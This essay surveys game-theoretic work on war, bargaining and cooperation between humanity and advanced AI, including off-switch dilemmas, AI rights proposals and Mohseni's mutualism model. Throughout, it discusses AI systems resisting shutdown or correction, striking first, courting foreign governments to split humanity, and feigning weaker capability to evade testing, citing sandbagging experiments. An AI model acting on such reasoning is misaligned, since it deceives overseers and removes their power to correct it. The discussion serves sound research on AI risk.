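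Two sides that are equally unsure who would win can still agree on the odds, so uncertainty alone doesn't cause war. Goldstein expects people and AI to disagree about the odds, partly because they may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He also thinks many people will be overconfident. Someone who sees AI as an obedient tool will put humanity's chance of victory at 100%. If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, that person will refuse any settlement that gives people less than 80%. The AI would accept the remaining 20% only if it put its own chance of winning at 25% or lower.

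Either side might also bluff, and a bluff is harder to detect when nobody knows how strong the AI is. Countries usually bluff by exaggerating their strength, but an AI that people could still shut down or restrict might instead try to look harmless. In a reply to critics of an earlier paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention experiments in which leading models pretended to be less capable than they were to avoid closer scrutiny. If a powerful AI succeeded at this, people would underestimate it and demand more than it would accept.

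### A rival that keeps improving

Goldstein's second cause of war is a shift in power from people to AI. He gives reasons to expect AI's chance of winning a war to rise. AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power, and some abilities appear suddenly. AI can also help design better AI, which could make progress much faster.

Sudden gains in power are the most dangerous, as they are between countries. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent such a gain. People might attack a rapidly improving AI for the same reason, and an AI that expected this might attack first.

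People and AI might try to avoid war by agreeing on an off-switch for the AI. Goldstein points out that such an agreement would itself shift power, because an AI that people can turn off is less able to win a war.

In the earlier example of a power shift, one side's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.1, and it could then count on at most 0.28 of each later pot. An AI that accepted an off-switch could be in the same position, whatever people had promised. If it cares enough about the future, it will fight now rather than accept the switch.

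But people have the same problem if there is no switch. If the AI improves until its chance of winning is 0.9, people can rely on no more than 0.28, so they too have a reason to fight now. The same problem arises in a dispute over whether the AI may improve itself, since the AI gives up future strength if people forbid it and people give up theirs if they allow it.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift some power to the AI. That seems too pessimistic, given Powell's finding that a power shift in small steps need not lead to war. An agreement could let the AI improve a little at a time and adjust each side's share after every step. Or the off-switch could cover only some of the AI's computers. But both sides would need to be able to measure each step, and after enough small steps one side could still end up helpless.

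### Fighting without shared limits

Even after a war has started, both sides can gain by limiting it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited war and total war, in which it tries to disable the other side completely. The table shows what people and the AI each get.

| | AI fights a limited war | AI fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **People fight a limited war** | People 0.4, AI 0.4 | People 0, AI 0.3 |
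| **People fight a total war** | People 0.3, AI 0 | People 0.1, AI 0.1 |

If people expect the AI to hold back, they should hold back too, because a payoff of 0.4 is better than 0.3. If they expect the AI to fight a total war, they should do the same, because 0.1 is better than 0. The AI faces the same choice. Both prefer a limited war, but each will choose it only if it trusts the other to do so too.

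With these numbers, each side will hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will too. Suppose people put the chance at only 40%. Holding back is then worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to them, while total war is worth 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18. They choose total war, although they would have liked to avoid it. The AI may have intended to hold back, but if it sees what people are about to do, it will choose total war as well. Both then end up with 0.1 instead of the 0.4 they would have had if both had held back.

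People might need even more reassurance than this, because being the only side to hold back could mean extinction. If we score that outcome at −0.4 instead of 0, people should hold back only if they are more than 83% sure that the AI will.

Human enemies often limit their wars without a formal agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with what he called focal points, choices that stand out to everyone. When he asked people to pick the same positive number without talking, they tended to choose 1. In war, a coastline or the difference between ordinary and nuclear weapons can stand out in the same way. China and the United States fought each other in Korea in the 1950s without invading each other's territory.

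Goldstein thinks war between people and AI would lack most of these limits, because they usually depend on both sides having something similar to lose. A country spares its enemy's cities partly because it wants the enemy to spare its own. An AI may have no cities, and no civilians either if any copy of it can fight. A ban on biological weapons would protect only people. The AI's data centres might be inside human cities, so that people couldn't bomb them without killing their own civilians.

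Goldstein may overstate how little the two sides would share. An AI that had learned from human writing would know about the Geneva Conventions and could guess which limits people would notice. It would also need power stations, cables and chip factories, which have fixed locations and which people need too, so both sides might spare the electricity grid. But an AI may not value anything as much as people value their children, in which case a threat of retaliation would restrain it less.

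### Fear of being attacked first

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig also considers a period in which people and AI could each destroy the other. In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence* (2025), he argues that writers such as Bostrom and Russell have concentrated on an AI that causes unexpected harm in carrying out its task, and have neglected the possibility that an AI would see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Trying to control the AI could then provoke the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

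Goldstein's game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the reward for being the only side to fight a total war rises from 0.3 to 0.5, for example because a surprise attack could quickly defeat the other side. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Trust then no longer helps, because a side gains by attacking even if it is certain the other will hold back.

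Rendall and colleagues describe a similar worry, citing Goldstein and Totschnig. If people thought they could stop an AI only before it became superintelligent, they would be tempted to act early, and the AI would anticipate that. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

Totschnig's warning is strongest when people try to impose control on an AI that already wants to survive and is able to resist. It is weaker for controls that developers build in before then, because the AI can't yet resist them. Giving up on control wouldn't remove people's fear of AI. Many would be more frightened of an AI that nobody could stop, and some governments would probably attack it sooner.

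### Who would be on each side?

When Goldstein introduced his paper in a forum post, a reader objected that neither humanity nor AI is likely to act as a single party. Goldstein replied that his argument only requires one AI, or several acting together, to become powerful enough to compete with human states. This addresses the objection about AI but not the one about humanity, which has no common government. Some countries might stay neutral or help the AI.

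Even a few defections would matter if the two sides were evenly matched. Suppose the AI has a strength of 50 and humanity is divided into two rival blocs, East and West, with 25 each. Together, they can match the AI. If East joins the AI, West faces an enemy three times as strong as itself. But once West has lost, East is left with an AI that may be twice as strong as East and no longer needs its help. East should therefore refuse the alliance unless it suspects that West is about to accept one. In that case, East faces the same choice as in Goldstein's game, because staying loyal to humanity is worthwhile only if the other bloc stays loyal too.

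An AI would have good reason to encourage such suspicions. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, preferably those with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promise to help them dominate the world. Germany took a comparable risk in April 1917, when it let Lenin cross its territory from exile in Switzerland to Russia, hoping that he would weaken its enemy. Lenin's government made peace with Germany within a year, but the Soviet Union, which he founded, captured Berlin in 1945.

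AI systems might be divided too, with some on our side. Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to compare a world with one superintelligent AI to a world with many, assuming each AI has a 50% chance of sharing human goals. If there is only one, people have a 50% chance of surviving. If there are many, about half would share our goals, and people might end up with roughly half of all resources if all the AIs bargained instead of fighting. Most of us would prefer that to an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

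Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt this comforting result. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining. Hostile AIs might easily wipe out humanity even with friendly ones around, and the friendly ones might be weaker because making them safe had reduced their abilities somewhat. The model also treats humanity as having one set of goals, but an AI loyal to East wouldn't necessarily defend West.

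### What would happen to conflicts among people?

A war with AI would give people new reasons to fight each other. The AI's computers would be in particular countries, and many would belong to companies. If West wanted to bomb a data centre in East, East might regard the attack as an act of war even if it also feared the AI. Governments would accuse each other, sometimes correctly, of secretly protecting an AI that was useful to them.

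Leaders might even start a war against AI for reasons that had little to do with it. Goldstein notes that some scholars see Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands as an attempt to distract people from problems at home. If AI had put many people out of work, a struggling government might find it a convenient enemy, especially since few voters would sympathise with AI. The government would be risking everyone's lives, so neighbouring countries would have good reason to try to prevent the war.

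An AI that attacked everyone at once would give human rivals the best reason to unite, so one capable of strategy would probably avoid that. It would do better to deal with governments one at a time, offering each something, for as long as it needed human help. If people won anyway, they would still have to decide who got the surviving computers and whether anyone could build another AI. The Allies who defeated Germany in 1945 split into opposing sides in the Cold War within a few years.

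### What if the AI wants little from us?

Goldstein's first assumption, that AI's goals conflict with ours, may be wrong. Some goals would leave people and AI with little to fight over. For example, an AI might want only to finish one piece of research and then stop, or to have people approve of its work. Goldstein himself suggests that AI systems may not care much about territory, the cause of many human wars.

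An AI can also want power without wanting it enough to fight. Cappelen and colleagues accept this point from one of their critics, who compares AI to countries. A country that seeks power doesn't usually try to destroy all its competitors, partly because its people care at least a little about foreigners. But Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries also deter each other, which requires roughly comparable power. They add that an AI might have stronger motives to seek power if people treated it badly, for example if they kept deleting AI systems and replacing them with newer ones.

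They therefore divide the risk into the chance that an AI seeks power and survival, the chance that people treat it very badly, and the chance of catastrophe if both are true. With invented figures of 60%, 50% and 20%, the risk by this route would be 6%. Halving the chance of bad treatment would halve the risk to 3%, even if nobody had learned how to give AI better goals.

Another reader of Goldstein's post thinks he is too hopeful, because people can't negotiate with a hurricane or an asteroid, and a dangerous AI might be more like those than like a rival country. But the AI Goldstein describes plans and predicts what others will do, so it can recognise that an offer is better than a damaging war, even if it has no sympathy for the people making it. The comparison fits better if an AI is so strong that it gains nothing from any offer we could make.

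### Goldstein's remedies

To help both sides agree on who would win, Goldstein recommends better tests of AI's abilities, especially those useful in war, and more research into how AI systems reach their decisions. He also suggests war games and designing AI to analyse evidence much as people do. Better tests would help, but Rendall and colleagues point out that leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

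Limits on how fast AI improves would address the power shift. Goldstein would restrict the use of AI to build better AI. Governments would need to set such limits before an AI was strong enough to resist them, since imposing them later would raise the same problem as the off-switch. The limits would also have to apply in every country with advanced AI, because a country without them would gain an advantage.

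Several of his proposals would make the two sides more alike, so that each had something the other could choose not to attack. Developers could keep civilian and military AI separate, or give AI systems bodies. People could give AI a territory such as Antarctica, so that a war might be over its borders rather than survival. He also borrows an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that nuclear powers publish "price lists". For AI, such a list might match each human city with a group of computers that people would destroy if the AI destroyed the city.

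Finally, Goldstein proposes giving AI a stake in peace through trade, legal rights and democracy. AI systems could become citizens of existing countries or have their own democratic state. He suggests democracy because democracies almost never go to war with each other, but the reasons for that peace may not apply to AI. One common explanation is that voters dislike wars in which they or their children might die, and an AI with backup copies has less reason to fear dying. If each copy had a vote, an AI could also win elections by copying itself.

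Some of the remedies work against each other. Goldstein also wants to make it harder for AI systems to unite, by building them in different ways and encouraging each to identify with a human country. He uses Schelling's example of a man with six bullets, who can hold off twenty people if they fail to act together. An AI state in Antarctica would make it easier for AI systems to act together by giving them a common government. Attaching them to countries would keep them apart, which would make a war between people and AI less likely. But the AI systems would then take sides in human quarrels, and rival countries would still have the same reasons to fight each other.

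### When AI becomes far stronger

Goldstein limits his argument to a wide middle range of AI ability. He says that models of this kind don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side loses less and less by fighting as the gap in power grows.

In the bargaining model, there is little room for a deal when war would destroy little. If an AI has a 99% chance of winning and war would destroy only 1% of the pot, the AI expects about 98% of the pot from fighting (0.99 × 0.99), and people expect about 1%. Both would do better with a deal that gave people between 1% and 2%. But the AI would gain at most 1% of the pot by making the deal instead of fighting, so it would do better to attack if negotiating with people and watching them used up more than that.

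One of Goldstein's readers doubts that the middle range is wide. If AI improved quickly enough, it might be weaker than humanity one year and far stronger the next, which would leave little time for a war between equals. But an AI's power could grow more slowly than its intelligence, because it would still have to build or take over factories, robots and power stations. During that time people could still do it serious damage, and they would know they were about to lose that ability.

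## Can cooperation last when one side is far stronger?

When an AI becomes so strong that people can hardly damage it, it no longer has to bargain with them to avoid a destructive war. The philosopher David Hume imagined a similarly unequal relationship in *Of Justice* (1751). He described rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind to ever resist us or make us suffer for mistreating them. Hume thought that compassion would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

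Hume thought people keep rules of property because the rules are useful to them. Two farmers of similar strength both gain by respecting a boundary, but a farmer gains little by respecting the boundary of someone who can't hit back. Hume says people are in this position towards animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to think they were in the same position towards "Indians", and abandoned humanity as well as justice. This suggests that the gentleness of the strong is poor protection for the weak. Hume also gives a more hopeful example, in which men acting together were strong enough to deny women all property, but women could usually win over enough of them to break up the alliance.

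Hume thought nobody would need justice if everything were as plentiful as air, or if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves. Weak creatures could live safely beside strong ones in either world. So an AI far stronger than us might leave us well off because we were still useful or dangerous to it, because it had no use for what we owned, or because it cared about us.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier treats moral rules as the terms that self-interested people would accept in a bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, each party must be able to contribute something, or at least threaten to disrupt the others' cooperation. This seems to leave out animals and severely disabled people, which some critics find unacceptable. Gauthier protects those who do take part by barring anyone from entering the bargain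 with an advantage gained by making others worse off. Someone who has seized a neighbour's field, for example, can't offer half of it back in return for a year's work. Gauthier reasons that people coerced into a deal are unlikely to keep it. But a party that can manage without the neighbour's work doesn't need to worry about whether the neighbour keeps the deal.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

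Economists' standard reason to expect trade between very unequal parties is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 machine parts or repair 20 roofs, while a person can design one part or repair one roof. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to repair a roof, it could design five parts, while the person could design only one. If the AI gives the person three designs for each roof the person repairs, the AI ends up with two more designs than if it had repaired the roof itself, and the person gets three designs instead of one.

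The economics writer Noah Smith argues on these grounds that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the supply of AI will always be limited. He notes an exception. If energy can be turned into more computing, starving people to make more AI could be profitable. The philosopher Aydin Mohseni takes up this exception in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026).

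Suppose the food, land and energy that support the roofer for an hour could run another copy of the AI for six minutes. The AI would repair two roofs in those six minutes, while the roofer would repair one in the hour. Someone who owned those resources and cared only about roofs would give them to the AI. That owner would support the roofer only if the same resources would run the AI for less than three minutes.

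Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain by trading what they already have, but it doesn't guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to live on, or that the stronger side will prefer trading to taking. People might also keep buying from each other because they like dealing with people, as Sam Altman expects. A barber could make a living cutting his neighbours' hair, but he and his neighbours would still need land and energy that an AI might want.

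### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that AI would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, thinks they underestimate how useful ants could be to us. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She guesses that $5 a day would lure them away from foraging. For that price they could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, which human cleaners charge about $35 an hour to do. They could also clean the insides of pipes and look for leaks behind walls.

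We can't force ants to do most of this work. We don't trade with them for it because we can't tell them what we want, and they may be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't arise. Grace concedes that AI may eventually do everything people can. We would then be less useful to it than ants could be to us.

Even then, she argues, a creature without useful skills can sometimes offer to get out of the way. If ants understood us, we could offer them a plate of honey in the garden to leave the house. The example also shows how little the weaker side might get. A household that would otherwise pay an exterminator $200 would gain from any deal with the ants that cost less, and the ants would accept the honey because the alternative is poison. Yet they might have been better off if nobody had built a house there.

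### Contracts and property for AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people could make cooperation more attractive by changing the law. At present an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals turn out to differ from the owner's, the owner can delete or retrain it, with the backing of the police and courts. The owner benefits from replacing a misaligned AI, but everyone shares the danger if the AI fights back. They model the situation with these payoffs, in which an attack by people includes shutting the AI down.

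| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

People and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, so each side attacks although both would prefer mutual peace. Threatening the AI with punishment won't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might not help much either. It would benefit the AI only at people's expense, so the AI would have little reason to believe people would keep honouring it.

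Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AI the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They think AI probably wouldn't need a vote. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time and use that time for its own goals. It couldn't rely on a contract in which both sides promised never to attack, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small trades, and their value adds up. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines.

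The calculation assumes that trade will last. If the relationship had more than a 0.06% chance of ending after each trade, the expected total would never reach 5,000. Mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. So contracts make peace worth more, but each side still has to trust the other. The model also leaves out the danger of an AI that trades until it is strong enough to win and keeps what it has earned, because an attacker in the model gets 5,000 in total however long it has been trading.

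The larger problem is that human work may lose its value to AI. If each trade were worth only 0.03 to the AI, matching the gain from an attack would take 166,667 trades, and if trades were worth nothing, no number would be enough. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer, but they largely set aside the most powerful AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

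People's property might still be safe if AIs needed the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law accepted by everyone matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from what they own. Pensioners already do this, and younger, stronger people rarely rob them. But a legal system can protect the strong from each other without protecting the weak. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Six years later, soldiers drove the Cherokee off it, and white Americans went on enforcing contracts with each other.

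### An AI that needs nothing from us

Being useful to a stronger group doesn't always protect the weaker one. Slaveholders in the American South treated enslaved people terribly because their labour was so valuable. Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. As Mohseni summarises the argument, satisfying people who want only to consume takes few resources, so an AI with limited goals has little to gain by hurting them.

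Suppose an AI economy produced a million times as much as the world does today. It could give people as much as they now produce by giving up a millionth of its output. If attacking them carried even a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing everything, the expected loss from an attack would be ten times as large as the gift.

Cooperation lasts only while people can do some damage, or while the AI has some wish to see them live well. The AI would not spare people just because doing so took little from it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with sunlight. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could leave the Earth alone and lose almost nothing. But a man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is a similarly tiny share of his wealth.

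Barnett's argument is stronger if the AI has no use for what people own. We leave most of the deep sea alone because few of us want to go there. But people live on land with minerals and sunlight, which are useful for almost any large project.

### What a bargain guarantees

Mohseni's model compares how well people do under a peaceful bargain with AI with how well they did before AI. There is one unit of resources, and people receive a share *x*. Their payoff is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive the resources are in their hands. Before AI, they had the whole unit and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1) = 0.632. The payoff can approach 1 but never reach it.

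Several other quantities determine how much the AI gives them:

- Capability is how much of its own goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources.
- Independence is the fraction of that productivity it would keep without people's work.
- Each side's outside option is what it gets if bargaining fails.
- Bargaining power determines how the two sides divide the gains from agreeing, and includes advantages such as patience and speed.
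- Alignment, from 0 to 1, is the weight the AI puts on people's payoff compared with its own goal.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. People then need only a tenth of the resources to get 0.632, as they did before AI, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. The AI doesn't care about people but needs their work, which they can do if they have a twentieth of the resources. If bargaining fails, people lose half of what they had before AI in the conflict, leaving them with 0.316.

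If the AI has all the bargaining power, it will give people as little as it can. They would accept a share of about 0.038, which is worth 0.316 to them, but they need 0.05 to keep working. The AI therefore gives them 0.05, and their payoff is 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.393. There is no war, and both sides prefer this deal to one, but people are 38% worse off than they were before AI.

People could do far better with more bargaining power. If losing their help would halve the AI's productivity, it would give up almost half of the resources to keep that help. A half share would bring them 0.993. So the same invention could make people much richer or much poorer, depending on how the two sides divide the gains.

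A bargain guarantees each side only what it could get without a deal. Having no deal could leave people worse off than they were before AI, because the AI can fight them for land and energy or outbid them. Gauthier's rule that no one may start bargaining from an advantage gained at someone else's expense would give people at least what they had before. But the AI has a selfish reason to follow that rule only if it needs their willing cooperation.

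As the AI becomes more independent, even excellent negotiators can't get people's payoff back to 0.632. When the AI would keep 90% of its productivity without people, their help is worth at most a tenth of the resources to it, which is exactly the share they need to match their old payoff. Above 95%, their help isn't worth even a twentieth, so the AI stops giving them resources and their payoff falls to 0.316. The AI's capability doesn't change this, because an AI twice as capable gains twice as much from people's help but also gives up twice as much with each unit of resources it hands over.

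People could also get a share by threatening to do damage. In this example, a fully independent AI that didn't care about them would leave them more than a tenth of the resources only if it would lose more than a tenth of what it could produce in a conflict. A fixed amount of damage matters less as the AI grows. Someone who could destroy 1 unit of output would threaten a tenth of an AI economy that produced 10 units, but only a thousandth of one that produced 1,000.

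Growth can help people too. If AI made resources 1,000 times as productive in human hands, people would need only a thousandth of them to match their old payoff, and threatening a little more than a thousandth of the AI's output would be enough to keep the peace. Barnett's case is strongest here. The peace would still be uneasy, because the AI would be better off without people.

### How much an AI would have to care

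If people have neither kind of leverage, they depend on the AI's alignment. Take a fully independent AI with all the bargaining power. When people have a tenth of the resources, giving them slightly more raises their payoff at a rate of 3.68 per unit. The AI loses some of its own goal, at a rate equal to its capability. If its alignment is *α*, it will go on giving past a tenth only if

*α* × 3.68 > (1 − *α*) × capability.

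When the AI's capability is 10, *α* has to be above 0.73. The table shows how this threshold changes as AI improves, first if human productivity stays at 10 and then if it keeps pace with the AI's capability.

| AI's capability | Alignment required if human productivity stays at 10 | Alignment required if human productivity keeps pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.73 |

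In the middle column, each unit of resources becomes more valuable to the AI but not to people, so the AI has to care about people more and more. In the last column, each unit becomes more valuable to both at the same rate, and people need fewer units.

These figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs. If we doubled every number that measures human welfare, the first figure would fall from 0.73 to 0.58, even though nothing about the AI had changed. So we can't test a real AI and conclude that it has reached 0.73. But the units don't affect whether the requirement rises towards 1 or levels off.

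### Would an AI always want more?

The requirement approaches 1 only if the AI's goal is what Mohseni calls insatiable, meaning that the value of extra resources to the AI grows without limit compared with their value to people. The usual argument for instrumental convergence supports part of this, since more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but it doesn't show that the value of each extra unit keeps rising as the AI becomes more capable.

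An AI's goal could be open-ended, such as proving as many theorems as possible, or have a natural end, such as curing a list of diseases. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values, first with a goal whose value grows with capability and then with one whose value doesn't. An alignment of at least 0.9 was required in 42% of the combinations with the first goal and in none with the second. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities, but they show that the required alignment depends heavily on the AI's goal.

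But people may want to be able to correct the AI as well as have material comfort. The AI must then care about them enough to accept correction, even if its goals are modest. Suppose control counts for half of people's welfare and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. If full control gives people a 10% chance of changing what the AI does, its alignment must be at least 0.17 for it to accept that control. If the chance is 50%, its alignment must be at least 0.5. So the better people get at correcting an AI, the more it must care about them to accept correction.

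The model also assumes that the AI loses whatever people keep. That is true of land and energy in the same place, but not of everything. Mohseni accepts that if the AI could pursue its goals without taking anything people had, people would keep their old payoff even if bargaining failed. This is Hume's world of plenty. An AI working far from Earth might be in that situation for a long time, but one with limitless goals would eventually find a use for the Earth too.

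### Many AIs with different goals

AIs might not act as one party. If several competed for people's help, they would bid up its price, as employers do when workers are scarce. But none would pay more than the help was worth, so once AIs could produce 99% as much without people, even the strongest competition would bring people no more than 1% of the resources.

Some AIs might also take people's side, as some men took women's side in Hume's example. But an AI that gives a tenth of its resources to people has less left to grow with than one that gives nothing, so the selfish one could eventually control nearly everything.

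Developers, customers or monitoring systems could keep selfish AIs from outcompeting kind ones by punishing the selfish ones. Suppose kind AIs give people 10% of their resources and selfish AIs give nothing. If monitors catch 30% of the selfish AIs and take 40% of the resources of each one they catch, a selfish AI loses 12% on average. That is more than the 10% it saves, so kind AIs win out. If monitors catch only 20%, the average loss is 8%, and selfish AIs win out instead.

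AIs may have to do the monitoring, because people can't keep up. The monitors then become less reliable as selfish AIs spread among them. Starting from the 12% loss, selfish AIs take over if they make up more than a sixth of all the AIs, and die out if they make up less. This picture is simplified, because developers who notice the problem can retrain or withdraw a whole family of models at once.

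### Soybeans, mitochondria and horses

Biologists call a relationship a mutualism if both species do better than they would without each other. Salib and Goldstein mention small fish that safely enter the mouths of predators to clean their teeth. Many such relationships depend on one partner's ability to withhold something. For example, bacteria living in soybean roots supply the plants with nitrogen. When Toby Kiers and colleagues (2003) prevented the bacteria from supplying nitrogen, the plants gave them less oxygen, and the bacteria reproduced about half as much.

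A very unequal partnership can last a very long time. Mitochondria, which power our cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside a larger cell more than a billion years ago. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, so the host largely controls them, but it still needs them. A microbe called *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do an essential job that mitochondria do in other cells, then lost its mitochondria altogether.

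Domestic animals can survive because people want something from them and control their breeding. There are more than 20 billion chickens, but farmers kill most of those raised for meat when they are a few weeks old. If people became an AI's domestic animals, they might be numerous and well fed, but the AI would decide how they lived, much as Hume's weak creatures hold their possessions only by permission.

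Horses show what can happen to the weaker side when its work is no longer needed. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. They could still pull ploughs as well as before, but feeding them had taken roughly a quarter of the country's cropland, and tractors did the work without needing feed. This is the roofer's problem on a national scale. Horse numbers later recovered somewhat because people enjoy riding, so many of today's horses exist because people are fond of them.

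Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, we own property, make laws and can anticipate being replaced. These advantages give us time to act, but they don't guarantee us a place once an AI can do without our work and ignore our laws.

### Who would keep their leverage?

An AI would deal with particular companies, workers and governments, not with people as a whole. Suppose it needs a rare mineral, worth 50 to it, that either of two countries could supply. Each country would get 4 without a deal and needs 10 to be as well off as before AI. If one asks for 40, the other can win the contract by asking for 30, and they keep underbidding each other until the price is 4. Both end up worse off than before AI, even though the AI needs what they sell.

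If a single country controlled both mines, it could hold out for nearly 50. Leverage therefore comes from controlling something the AI can't get elsewhere. This gives each country a reason to seize or wreck the other's mine, even if they have no older quarrel. They could form a cartel instead, but either could gain by secretly undercutting the agreed price. The AI would have good reason to encourage that or to open a third mine.

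British coal miners gained and lost leverage of this kind within about ten years. In early 1974, their strike left the country short of electricity and helped bring down the government. When they struck again in 1984, the next Conservative government had stockpiled coal, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strike failed after a year. The miners did much the same work as before, but the government could now manage without those on strike.

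Advanced chips are the most obvious equivalent today. They depend on a few factories, many of them in Taiwan, and on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. People who want to govern AI often propose controlling the supply of chips. This could preserve some human power over AI, but only for the people who controlled the supply.

In Mohseni's example, an elite 5% of people control what the AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, they stay at least as well off as before AI until it is 92% independent. When it is only 50% independent, the other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to avoid becoming worse off. Much of this gap comes from assuming that the 95% bargain less effectively and lose more in a conflict. If they matched the elite in both respects, they would need no alignment at 50% independence. We can't tell from the example how large the gap would really be, but it does show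 how people could be better off on average while most were worse off.

People and AI would probably disagree about when to stop making AI more capable and independent. In Mohseni's model, people can halt this transition, and they do so if they expect a worse deal afterwards. Sometimes both sides would have gained by continuing, but the AI couldn't credibly promise to share the gains once it no longer needed people. A fairly well-aligned AI doesn't necessarily help. In one set of examples, halts that missed a gain for both sides occurred in 65% of cases when the AI had no concern for people, and in 86% when its alignment was 0.8. The more aligned AI gave people so much at first that they had more to lose by continuing. These halts disappeared only when alignment reached about 0.998.

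A small group that controlled the chips could safely wait longer than everyone else, and might oppose a halt that most people needed. The two sides might also disagree about how close the danger was. If people would stop any highly capable AI they discovered, even an AI that wished them well might pretend to be weaker to avoid being stopped. People would then learn little from its poor test results about whether it was time to stop.

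If AI remained a tool with no goals of its own, its owners would take its place in the model, and alignment would refer to how much the owners cared about everyone else. Political scientists have found that governments with large oil revenues tend to be less accountable to their citizens, partly because they rely less on taxing them. Owners who no longer needed other people's work would be even freer to ignore those people, and much of the conflict would be between the owners and everyone else.

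People who had lost their leverage could try to regain it by voting for a share of what AI produced, while votes still counted. They could also threaten whatever the AI and its owners still needed. A strike wouldn't help people whose work nobody wanted, but they might still be able to cut the power line to a data centre, and those who depended on it would then have a reason to fight them.
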